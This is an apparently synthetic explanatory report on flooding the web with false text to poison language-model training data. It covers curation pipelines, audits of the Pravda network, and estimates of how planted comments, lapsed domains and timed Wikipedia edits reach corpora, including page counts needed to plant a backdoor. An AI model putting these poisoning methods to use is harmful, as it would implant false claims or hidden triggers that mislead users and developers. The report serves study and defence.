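# Flooding AI training data with false information: how well it works, how it may improve, and how to defend against it

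## How web text becomes training data and what flooding means

Data flooding means publishing large amounts of false text on the open web in the hope that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, will train on it. It is a form of data poisoning, which means putting material into training data to change how the trained model behaves. Flooding might work because developers need trillions of words to train these models, take a large part of them from web pages that strangers wrote, and can't read all of that text first.

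*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can do little more than any other web user. The attacker can publish text, post comments, and try out the filtering tools that some developers release, but cannot see the developer's data and does not know which pages a crawler (a program that collects web pages automatically) will visit. Whether a planted page reaches a model depends on systems that other people run, and those systems discard most of their input.

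### From web page to corpus

The first stop for a false article on a small website is often Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives a large sample of the web roughly every month and gives the archive away. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, all fetched between 7 and 20 August. About a third of the addresses were new to the archive, so a recent page has some chance of being collected. Common Crawl counted slightly more pages in its November crawl, at 2.2 billion. Site owners can keep their pages out with robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers should not fetch, but someone who wants to plant text will not do that.

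The archive holds raw page code. Developers run it through a curation pipeline to produce a corpus, the collection of documents on which a model trains. *FLUX* (2026), a paper about one such pipeline, says that existing pipelines use different filters but largely share a core design, so one well-documented pipeline can show much of how the others work. The pipeline for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is well documented because the institute publishes its training data and code along with the models. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues describe starting from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from the end of 2024.

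First, a program extracts the main text of each page, removing menus, footers and page code. Rule-based filters then drop pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, along with documents that are too short or too long, are full of symbols or internal repetition, or contain stock spam phrases. A language detector keeps only pages that contain English. All of these rules test form rather than accuracy, so a tidy false article passes as easily as a true one.

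The next step removes duplicates in three rounds. The first deletes exact copies. The second finds near-copies, such as one article on several domains with different headers, and keeps only the most recently crawled version. The third cuts long passages that recur across the corpus, leaving at least one occurrence of each. A thousand copies of one article therefore shrink to a single document, so volume helps a flooder only if the wording varies. The reported reductions are large. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a pipeline run over twelve years of Common Crawl, in which removing exact duplicates alone cut the corpus from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

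The order of the steps differs between pipelines. The Olmo 3 team applied its quality classifier, a small model that scores documents, at the end. The team trained it to distinguish ordinary web text from a mix of worked answers to instructions, explanations from a Reddit forum and conversations with chatbots. The training text was not sorted by whether it was true, so a high score means only that a page resembles a clear answer to somebody's question.

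The team then divided the surviving pages into 24 topics, split each topic into 20 quality tiers, and sampled unevenly from these groups to build the training mix. In an example plotted by Ettinger and colleagues, the mix leaves out the bottom 40 percent of pages by quality and includes the top 5 percent seven times each. A false page that scores well can therefore be repeated in the training data, even if the site's owner published it only once.

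The document counts below come from Ettinger and colleagues; the percentages follow from them.

| Stage | Web documents left | Share of the start |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl snapshots | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| After rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion | 15% |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
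| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

Much of the starting data consists of the same pages crawled again over the years, and removing the repeats doesn't remove an article as long as one copy stays. The last line therefore doesn't give the odds that a given article survives. An attacker would want to know the inclusion probability, the chance that text planted on a web page ends up in the final corpus, which has to be measured separately.

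Developers measure the finished corpus in tokens, the units of text a model reads, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Olmo 3's mix has 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76 percent come from web pages, 14 percent from academic PDFs, 7 percent from program code, and 0.04 percent from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks combined. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained a much bigger model on 20 trillion tokens. Filtered web pages and synthetic web text made up about 49 percent of the first 15 trillion and 38 percent of the last 5 trillion, or a little over nine trillion tokens in total. Graf and colleagues caution that the leading commercial labs may crawl and filter differently, so the open pipelines are only a guide to theirs.

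### From corpus to chatbot

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The model reads passages from the corpus, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. It does this the same way for true and false sentences, so only other text in the corpus that contradicts an error can correct it at this stage.

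Pretraining yields a base model, which can continue a text but does not behave like an assistant. The Olmo 3 team trained its base model on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material, heavy on mathematics, code and question-answering, and gave it some practice with long documents. The team then post-trained the model on example conversations to imitate, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and a reward signal strengthens the attempts that succeed. NVIDIA's recipe is similar but adds a step in which more than ten specialised models act as teachers for the final one. Developers select or generate most post-training material themselves, so outsiders who publish websites have little opportunity to influence it. False information from flooding therefore has to enter mainly through pretraining and persist through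 the later stages.

This process is slow. Olmo 3's web text stops at 31 December 2024, and the team's report came out almost a year later, in December 2025. Training the larger of the two base models took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and post-training took about nine more days.

### Three aims of an attack

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the first known case of data poisoning to 2006, when researchers corrupted a system that learned to recognise computer worms. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, and this classification applies fairly well to language models.

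One aim is to make a model worse in general. In an early attack on spam filters, attackers trained the filter on "spam" messages stuffed with words from legitimate mail, and it began to block legitimate mail. NIST notes that simple attacks of this kind may need a large share of the training data, and that developers can usually spot the damage in their ordinary performance tests. A large share is hard to reach for a language model. Even one percent of Olmo 3's training mix is 59 billion tokens. Web documents in its pool average roughly 840 tokens, so about 70 million of the attacker's pages would have to still be in the corpus after all the filtering.

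A second aim is to make a model assert particular false claims, such as that one company's vaccine is safer than another's. The rest of the model's behaviour stays the same, so general test scores barely change, and people notice the problem only if they ask about the topic and know the right answer. NIST calls such targeted attacks notoriously hard to defend against. The amount of text they require presumably depends on how much accurate text the corpus contains on the same subject, so a false rumour about an obscure village would take less than one about the moon landing.

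The third is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen phrase, the trigger, is in the prompt. The first backdoors were in image classifiers. In 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training pictures and changed their labels, and the classifier learned to mislabel any picture with the patch. A backdoor is hard to notice in normal use because normal prompts do not contain the trigger. It may also require few documents. Graf and colleagues cite an experiment in which 250 were enough, whatever the size of the model.

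These categories overlap. One attack makes a model answer with nonsense whenever certain phrases come up. Graf and colleagues count it as an attack on the model's quality, but it is built like a backdoor. NIST's evidence on how much poisoned data an attack needs and what traces it leaves comes mostly from classifiers for images, mail and malware. Language models have no single accuracy score or fixed list of labels, so the pattern is a reasonable starting guess that experiments on language models have to confirm.

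### Why a false answer does not prove poisoning

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website that ranked tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and based the ranking on a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Google and ChatGPT were repeating the story within 24 hours, he recalls in the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes Germain's account and adds only that people will widely trust these systems even though the systems do not deserve it.

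The heading is almost certainly wrong about the mechanism, because a single Common Crawl snapshot takes two weeks to collect and training takes months. A 24-hour turnaround fits retrieval, in which a chatbot uses live search results when it answers. The software runs a search and puts the text of the pages it finds into the model's prompt. The model then writes an answer from that text, but the model itself does not change. OpenAI runs separate crawlers for training and search. GPTBot collects pages that may go into training, and OAI-SearchBot supplies ChatGPT's search feature. A third program, ChatGPT-User, fetches pages when a user's question calls for them.

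Other details of the episode support the same conclusion. Some chatbots' answers said the article might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while the answers seemed to treat it more seriously. The edit could not have changed a model that was already trained. On the morning Schneier's post went up, an anonymous reader asked the chatbot Grok the question and reported that its answer described the stunt as a fake and mentioned Schneier's blog, which had carried the story for less than four hours. The hoax also worked like a search-engine trick. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's figures show almost no searches for the topic, which makes it easy to dominate. Another journalist, Katie Notopoulos, tried to take the title with her own article and failed. Germain guesses that this was because more pages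 were already repeating his version. Anthropic's Claude was not fooled by the original hoax.

A model can also give a false answer without any attacker being involved. Google's AI summaries once recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza, which Germain attributes to the product pulling in material from all over the internet. Models also make things up. To show that someone poisoned the training data, an investigator would at least have to turn off web search and see whether the false claim persists. A better test is to train the same model with and without the planted text and compare the results, but only someone with the data and the computers can do that.

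Retrieval and training can use the same web pages. OpenAI states that it may use one crawl for both purposes if a site allows both of its crawlers, so a page that fools a search-based answer today may be in a training corpus next year. In the hot-dog case, that corpus would also contain many articles explaining that the contest never happened.

### Who floods, and what would show that it works

State propagandists have the most obvious motive. The usual example is the Pravda network, whose roughly 150 Moscow-based news sites publish tens of thousands of articles a week, according to Lawfare. Opponents of AI spread false text as sabotage. The Poison Fountain project offers site owners corrupted text to feed to crawlers, and the blog post *When the Internet Lies to AI* recounts how, in June 2026, members of the Reddit forum r/poisonAI spread an invented report that Donald Trump had died of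 rabies until an AI assistant repeated it. Marketers want chatbots to recommend their products, and Germain cites a study in which about 44 percent of ChatGPT's answers to "best product" questions cited a blog post by a company that had ranked itself first. Fraudsters are harder to document, though Germain found chatbots drawing on a fake study that a company had put online to promote a medical product.

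Most of these cases concern what chatbots said, which, as argued above, does not settle whether their training data was affected. Assessing flooding itself requires evidence on whether the text gets past the crawler, the filters and the removal of duplicates, whether the model learns it and still shows it after post-training, and whether the developer can find it, either in the corpus before training or in the model afterwards.

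## The Pravda network and the evidence that it reaches chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of websites that automatically republish pro-Russian news in dozens of languages. It went online in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, first described it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. Viginum says that TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea, runs the network. The network is separate from the website Pravda.ru.

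The network only republishes material from other sources. Its software copies text from Russian state outlets such as RT and TASS and from pro-Russian Telegram channels, translates it, and posts it on sites aimed at particular countries, languages, organizations or people, including Estonia, NATO and Emmanuel Macron. In *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*, the American Sunlight Project (2025) counted 97 such sites across 182 domains and subdomains.

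Hardly anyone reads the Pravda sites. According to NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, one of the English-language sites averages 955 visitors a month, compared with an estimated 14.4 million for RT's site (*A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, 2025). The network's accounts on X average 23 followers. The sites also lack a search function and scroll unreliably, which suggests that their owners don't much care whether people can use them.

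### How much the network publishes

The best-known estimate of the Pravda network's output, 3.6 million articles in 2024, is an extrapolation. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, picked ten of the network's sites at random and counted what each published during 48 hours in January or February 2025. The average was 213 articles per site, which scales up to about 20,000 articles every two days across the whole network, or more than 3.6 million a year. NewsGuard then gave that total as the figure for 2024, a year the sample did not cover.

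The estimate is also rough. The Serbian-language site supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample, so a sample without it might have halved the estimate. A sample that included the US site could have raised it, because that site published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. The American Sunlight Project therefore thinks its estimate is too low.

By May 2025 the network was publishing up to 23,000 articles a day, compared with about 10,000 in an estimate from early that year. The first figure is a peak and the second an average, so they conflict less than they seem to. The network was also still growing, and even without growth, eight sites as busy as the US one would account for the difference.

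All of these totals count each copy of a story as a separate article. If the software translates one Telegram post for thirty sites, the post counts as thirty articles, so the number of distinct stories must be far smaller. In a pipeline like Olmo 3's, the language filter and the removal of near-copies would therefore discard most of the network's volume before training.

### Whether AI training is the target

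The network's purpose of influencing AI is inferred mainly from its huge output and small readership. The American Sunlight Project, which calls the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model), wrote that the network "appears" to be set up for it and listed two other explanations. One is mass saturation, or putting pro-Russian material in as many places as possible. The other is the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a claim more readily after meeting it several times, especially from sources that look independent. Both explanations depend on human readers, and the sites have few, but the operators may have failed to attract them or may care more about search rankings than regular visitors.

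Other organisations have been more confident. NewsGuard wrote that it had "confirmed" a deliberate strategy of infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve. Its most striking evidence is a talk by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. In January 2025 he told a conference there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The network has spread some of Dougan's stories, but NewsGuard offers no evidence that he helps to run it. He may also have been exaggerating. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often overstate their influence to justify their budgets.

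The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of a US think tank called the Atlantic Council, thinks the network's aim is "almost certainly" to shape chatbots' answers. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes how the sites make themselves easy to crawl, with a robots.txt file and a sitemap, a directory from which a crawler can collect every link. This would help anyone who wants their text in training data, but it is also ordinary search-engine optimisation, so the sites would have these files under any of the three explanations.

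The operator's motive makes little difference to the effect on models, since crawlers collect the pages either way. It matters more for predicting what the network will do next. An operator who wanted to change models would presumably start to vary the wording and choose topics that few other sources cover, instead of mass-translating RT's latest articles.

### Why one audit found 33 percent and another 5 percent

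Two audits from 2025 tested whether the network's claims turn up in chatbots' answers. They reached very different numbers.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025 (tests on 22 April) |
| Chatbots | Ten | Four: ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in three styles | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Repetition | One run of 45 prompts per chatbot | Four runs each in Manchester and Bern |
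| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counts as a false answer | Repeats the claim, even with a caveat urging caution | Confirms the claim |
| False answers | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers linking to Pravda sites | 12% | 8% |

The last row shows that the two teams found Pravda links at fairly similar rates. Their figures for how often a chatbot endorsed a false claim differ much more, probably mostly because the teams asked different questions.

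NewsGuard put each claim to the chatbots in three ways. An "innocent" prompt asked about it neutrally, a "leading" prompt assumed that it was true and asked for details, and a "malign" prompt asked for misinformation outright, sometimes with instructions meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The 33 percent covers all three types. One prompt was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" The Ukrainian president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, which was never available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for the supposed ban. When Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", none of the 32 answers linked to a Pravda site.

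An audit that varied the wording of its questions supports the same conclusion. In 2025, ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, asked four chatbots in five languages neutral, biased and malicious questions about the war. Sources tied to the Russian state appeared in just over 10 percent of answers to neutral questions and almost a quarter of answers to malicious ones.

Other differences may have contributed. NewsGuard scored answers more strictly, counting one as misinformation if it repeated a claim, even if it also advised caution. Alyukov and colleagues ran their tests a month after NewsGuard published, when a chatbot with web search could find NewsGuard's debunking of some of the claims. Neither rate measures how often ordinary users see Russian propaganda, because both teams chose claims they knew the network had spread.

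### The explanation by missing sources

Alyukov and colleagues instead attribute the Pravda links to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a topic finds only the propaganda and uses it. They argue that if flooding had changed the models in general, Pravda links should have appeared across all kinds of questions.

The three questions about widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, produced no Pravda links. Five questions taken from NewsGuard's report produced 14 links. The other 20 came from five questions about details found only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

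This pattern is suggestive, but it rests on less evidence than the total of 416 answers suggests. All 34 links came from answers to five questions. Copilot supplied 28 of them, citing Pravda in all eight of its answers to three questions and in half of its answers to a fourth. Grok-2 supplied the other six, and ChatGPT and Gemini supplied none. Asking the same question eight times shows how consistently a chatbot answers it, but adds little evidence about other questions. Two of the five very specific questions produced no Pravda links, so a gap in coverage was not always enough to make a chatbot cite Pravda.

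Data voids and flooding can both contribute when a chatbot repeats Pravda's claims, because a flooder's text is most likely to be repeated where nobody else has written about the subject. Alyukov and colleagues concede that someone could target such gaps on purpose. They doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the subject. That is a fair argument about intent, but a network that publishes this much will fill some gaps by accident.

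Reputable publishers may be adding to the problem. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank FDD, notes that premium newspapers in democracies usually charge for access or block AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Qatar and Turkey is free. This affects search results today, and it could also affect training, since a corpus cannot include articles its crawler could not fetch.

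### Why neither audit settles the training question

Many of the chatbot answers that NewsGuard quotes include a link, which is evidence that the chatbot retrieved a source while answering. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025 for the claim that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump. NewsGuard published the answer in March, too soon for the article to have been in the chatbot's training data, so the chatbot must have found it through search.

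The answers without links are harder to interpret. NewsGuard's percentages imply that 151 of the 450 answers were false. Only 56 answers in total linked to Pravda, so at least 95 of the false ones did not. Some of those came from two chatbots that never cite sources. A model might have learned the claim in training, found it through search without saying so, or repeated the premise of a leading question. Even a claim learned in training might have come from RT, since Pravda only republishes. NewsGuard's assertion that 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems goes far beyond its results, in which the chatbots cited 92 different articles.

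Alyukov and colleagues also cannot separate the effects of training from those of web search. They left search on and let each chatbot decide when to use it, because they wanted the answers that ordinary users get. The low rates they found cannot rule out some effect on the models' training, because good search results might have hidden it. Their evidence is therefore too weak to support the claim in their subtitle that the references "reflect information gaps, not manipulation".

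### Audits from 2026

The largest audit so far supports the lower figure. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University built a system that automatically writes questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. They put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports that the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives less than 10 percent of the time even when the questions came from propaganda, and less often when they came from ordinary news. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news far more often. The preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), criticises earlier audits for using few questions and not explaining how they chose them.

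NewsGuard's own results have changed as well. In August 2026 it worked with the US broadcaster NPR to test six chatbots and four search engines on 30 questions. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery, which Russia had actually shelled. Every chatbot caught the falsehood, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked false claims, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The monastery question assumed a falsehood, as the Truth Social one did, so better models or better search probably explain part of the improvement, though the claims and the set of chatbots had also changed.

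Researchers still find high rates when they deliberately look for gaps in coverage. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit, commissioned questions on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70 percent of its answers and Mistral Large in 71 percent. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60 percent of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 20 percent. Claude presented the claim as true in about a fifth of all its answers, and Mistral in about a third.

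Mistral also answered inconsistently. GDI asked it eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russia had not, but some answers stated the claim as fact. Others attributed it to the Russian defence ministry, with or without a warning, and others said there was no evidence for it. The claim was only weeks old, so these answers again depended on search.

The language of the question matters too. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6 percent cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. The share did not rise as the election approached. The researchers, who work at a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, attribute the differences mainly to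 how the assistants retrieve sources.

Only one of these later tests excluded web search. In June 2026 the Institute of the Estonian Language put 75 questions about 14 propaganda narratives to 60 models in English, Estonian and Russian. The models had to answer without search or other outside help, according to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest and Mistral's were in the bottom third, The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports. A Claude model also graded the answers, though disinformation experts validated its judgements.

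This design is the right one for studying what models have learned, but it cannot show the source. A low score could come from Pravda pages in the training data, from decades of Russian state media, or from post-training that did little to teach the model to challenge false premises. Researchers would have to examine the training data to distinguish between these causes.

### Pravda in Common Crawl

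The DFRLab researchers checked this as far as outsiders can, by searching Common Crawl for the output of several propaganda operations and then testing whether a model had memorised any of it. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

The growth is steep, but the pages are still a small share of the archive. Even if all 40,000 came from a single monthly crawl, they would make up only about one in 50,000 of its pages. For some attacks, though, the number of documents may matter more than their share. The archive also captures only part of what the site publishes, and DFRLab found that the number of pages in the sitemap was growing much faster than the number in the archive.

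Wikipedia, which developers value as training material, is a second route by which Pravda's claims could reach chatbots. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), an earlier DFRLab investigation, found 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages. A link does not add the linked article to the training data, but an editor who relied on the article may have repeated its claim on Wikipedia. The model would then get the claim from a source with a much better reputation.

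The researchers tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model, for memorisation. They gave it the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it continued with the rest. A base model suits this test because post-training can hide what a model has memorised.

The clearest example was an RT article from January 2023 about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year, and Llama reproduced it almost word for word. DFRLab thinks the repeated archiving probably explains this, which is possible, although Meta removes duplicates before training. RT articles also circulate on many other sites in slightly different versions, so the 17 captures may be only some of the copies in Llama's training data.

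The researchers then tried Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation. Common Crawl had collected nearly 10,000 pages from the operation's site Reliable Russian News during 2023, but Llama reproduced none of the text. DFRLab correctly concludes that a model does not necessarily learn text that is in the archive. But this result does not show that Meta's filters removed the pages, because models mainly memorise text that is repeated many times in their training data and may be unable to reproduce a page that appeared only once.

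The third operation was Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that run networks of sites presenting state media as independent news. Many of its pages load their text with JavaScript, code that runs in a visitor's browser. Common Crawl's crawler does not run JavaScript, so its copies of those pages lacked the text even before any filtering.

Glassbridge sites also carry paid press releases as plain text, and Llama had memorised some of them. It reproduced almost word for word a release in which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN announced a documentary about the Iraq War. It also reproduced phone numbers and addresses from other releases. But the CGTN release had also gone out through PR Newswire, a mainstream distribution service, so Llama may have memorised it from a copy published elsewhere.

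### Whether training data is "already compromised"

The evidence on the Pravda network does not support DFRLab's opening statement that LLM training data "has already been compromised". Llama's training data ends in December 2023, and the network published most of its content later. The researchers acknowledge that they could not evaluate whether Llama had memorised Pravda articles, and that Meta filters its data before training.

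The audit shows only that at least one widely used model memorised at least one false article from RT, a Russian state outlet. That is a real problem, but RT has millions of visitors and many republishers, so the case is weak evidence of what a flood of unread websites can do. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a *Nature* study of how state control of the media, especially in China, can influence models' outputs, and the RT case fits better with that study. DFRLab also did not test whether Llama would assert the article's claims in answer to a question, which is different from reciting the article from its first sentence.

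DFRLab also predicts that the Pravda pages now in Common Crawl will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, and that the effect will be stronger in languages with less training text. A stronger effect in those languages is plausible, since fewer accurate pages would compete with the false claims. Whether the pages will skew future models depends on filtering and on how models handle conflicting sources, and the audit measured neither.

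The network has had little time to show an effect through this route. Olmo 3's web text stops at the end of 2024, a month after DFRLab's count of 37 English articles. Models trained on crawls from 2025 onwards are the first that could have learned much from Common Crawl's English Pravda pages, and only from the pages that got through curation.

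## How planted text gets from a web page into a training set

DFRLab could count Pravda's pages in Common Crawl but could not tell whether they passed the filters and entered a training set. The best evidence on that step comes from researchers who estimated, without planting any text, how likely planted text was to reach a training set.

### Lapsed domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Most early research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could change the training data, and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identified two cheap ways an attacker could make such changes.

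One way to plant images in a training set is to buy expired domains. Image datasets are often too large to distribute, or raise copyright problems, so the publisher releases a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and every user downloads the images separately. Over the years, some of the domains expire. Anyone who buys one can put a different picture at the old address, and everyone who downloads the dataset after that will get the new picture. Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets and estimated that controlling 0.01 percent of the images in any of them would cost less than $60 a year.

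Poisoning an even smaller share of a dataset can be enough. In a private copy of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, the researchers chose ten target pictures and replaced 1,000 images for each one. A model trained on this copy gave six of the ten targets the wrong label the researchers had chosen. They also bought some of the lapsed domains, served only error messages from them, and over six months counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had actually used the attack.

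The obvious fix is to publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes. After Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, six datasets included hashes, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper still had none. Leaving them out makes some sense, because nobody had seen the attack used and a hash check also rejects files with harmless changes such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. A strict check would have discarded about 60 percent of the images still online.

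Dataset publishers still distribute links. LAION (2024), the non-profit behind several of these datasets, reissued its collection of five billion images as links after a safety clean-up. LAION's *Open by default* page also lists a dataset of 1.3 billion video links, but these point to video platforms, whose domains are unlikely to lapse.

Text corpora are less exposed to this attack because Common Crawl stores the text itself. Common Crawl says it cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity, so someone who buys a lapsed domain today cannot change what the crawler collected there last year. For the same reason, planted text stays in the old files even if a publisher asks for the page's removal. Common Crawl only hides the address in its public tools and leaves it out of later crawls.

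The other attack relies on timing. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes on a schedule, and a snapshot preserves any false edit present when the article is copied. The snapshot software copied articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. About a third of corrections took longer than an hour. From these figures, the researchers conservatively estimated that well-timed false edits could have got into the snapshot copies of 6.5 percent of English articles. Many smaller Wikipedias were more vulnerable, with a median of 8.2 percent across the other languages and a maximum of 25.3 percent.

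Carlini and colleagues made no edits, and they expect Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users to stop anyone from reaching such rates. According to Graf and colleagues, Wikipedia supplies 0.067 percent of the documents in Olmo 3's data pool, which works out to nearly seven million articles. A much lower rate might therefore still matter, since one percent of those articles would be almost 70,000 documents.

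Wikimedia has since dropped its mid-month snapshot, so an attacker now has one opportunity a month instead of two. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records this decision, made in January 2026 along with one to introduce a new export system, although the file containing only current articles still comes from the old system. Carlini and colleagues had recommended shuffling the order of the articles, or holding each snapshot back for a day so that moderators' corrections could go in. The 2026 change includes neither measure, and a monthly schedule is as easy to predict as a twice-monthly one.

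### The odds for a planted comment

Both of these attacks target a known source. Graf and colleagues studied one way to reach ordinary web pages, which is to post in their public comment sections. They wrote the inclusion probability as a product of three factors, each conditional on the one before:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that an outsider can add text to a page. To estimate it, the researchers searched the code of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive for signs of comment software and found them on 3.4 percent of the pages.

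P(captured) is the chance that the planted text is still there after the crawler has stored the page and a program has extracted the main text. To estimate this without posting anything on real websites, the researchers replaced the real comments in the archived copies with planted question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the text extractor from Dolma 3, the pipeline behind Olmo 3. The extractor kept the planted text in 71.9 percent of cases.

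P(not filtered) is the probability that a page passes three filtering steps, again based on figures from Dolma 3. The rule-based filters passed 28.8 percent of the pages, the English filter passed 40.4 percent of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1 percent of what remained, so 5.5 percent of the pages passed all three steps.

The inclusion probability is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 percent. To get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, which can be enough for a backdoor, an attacker would have to poison about 190,000 randomly chosen pages (250 ÷ 0.0013).

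| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen pages | | 190,000 |
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Comment is in the extracted text | 71.9% | 4,640 |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 1,340 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 250 |

Most of the 190,000 pages drop out at the first step because they have no comment section. An attacker can see that before posting and would skip them. About 4 percent of the pages with comments make it into the corpus, so the attacker would need only about 6,300 of those. The figure of 0.13 percent therefore reflects how much of the web is open to comments more than how well the filters work.

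The filters still remove about 95 percent of the comment pages that reach them, but they remove most ordinary pages too. The Olmo 3 team found that 15 percent of all web documents passed the rule-based and language filters, compared with about 12 percent of the comment pages here. Part of that loss comes from the English filter, which drops pages in other languages regardless of quality.

A comment's content seems to have little effect on whether its page passes the filters. When Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, 7.2 percent of the pages passed all the filters, compared with 5.5 percent with planted text. That is a relative drop of about a quarter, though the researchers do not consider it significant. They also had a language model reword planted comments over several rounds, telling it which earlier versions had survived, but survival did not clearly improve. A page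 with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 300 times the quality classifier's minimum. Content probably matters little because the filters score whole pages, and a few dozen words hardly change a long article's score.

### How far the estimate can be trusted

The true odds could be lower for several reasons. The 3.4 percent figure includes pages that have comment software but don't let strangers post. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment sections, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429, or 23 percent, accepted comments from people without an account. If the attacker used only those pages, and they survived filtering at the same rate, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03 percent, and getting 250 documents included would take more than 800,000 random pages. Many sites also have spam filters or human moderators, which the archived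 page code doesn't show. The researchers checked that comments can get through on private copies of common blog software, but those copies had default settings and no moderators.

The estimate also leaves out the chance that the crawler never returns to a page after the comment is posted, because all the sampled pages were already in Common Crawl.

The effect of removing duplicates is harder to judge. It made no difference in the experiment, but the experiment sampled pages from a single crawl, which contain few copies of each other. In the full Olmo 3 pipeline, this step removed three quarters of the documents that had passed the earlier filters. Removing duplicates might help the attacker in some cases, because Olmo 3 keeps the most recently crawled version of a near-copy, so a page with a new comment would replace its older, clean version.

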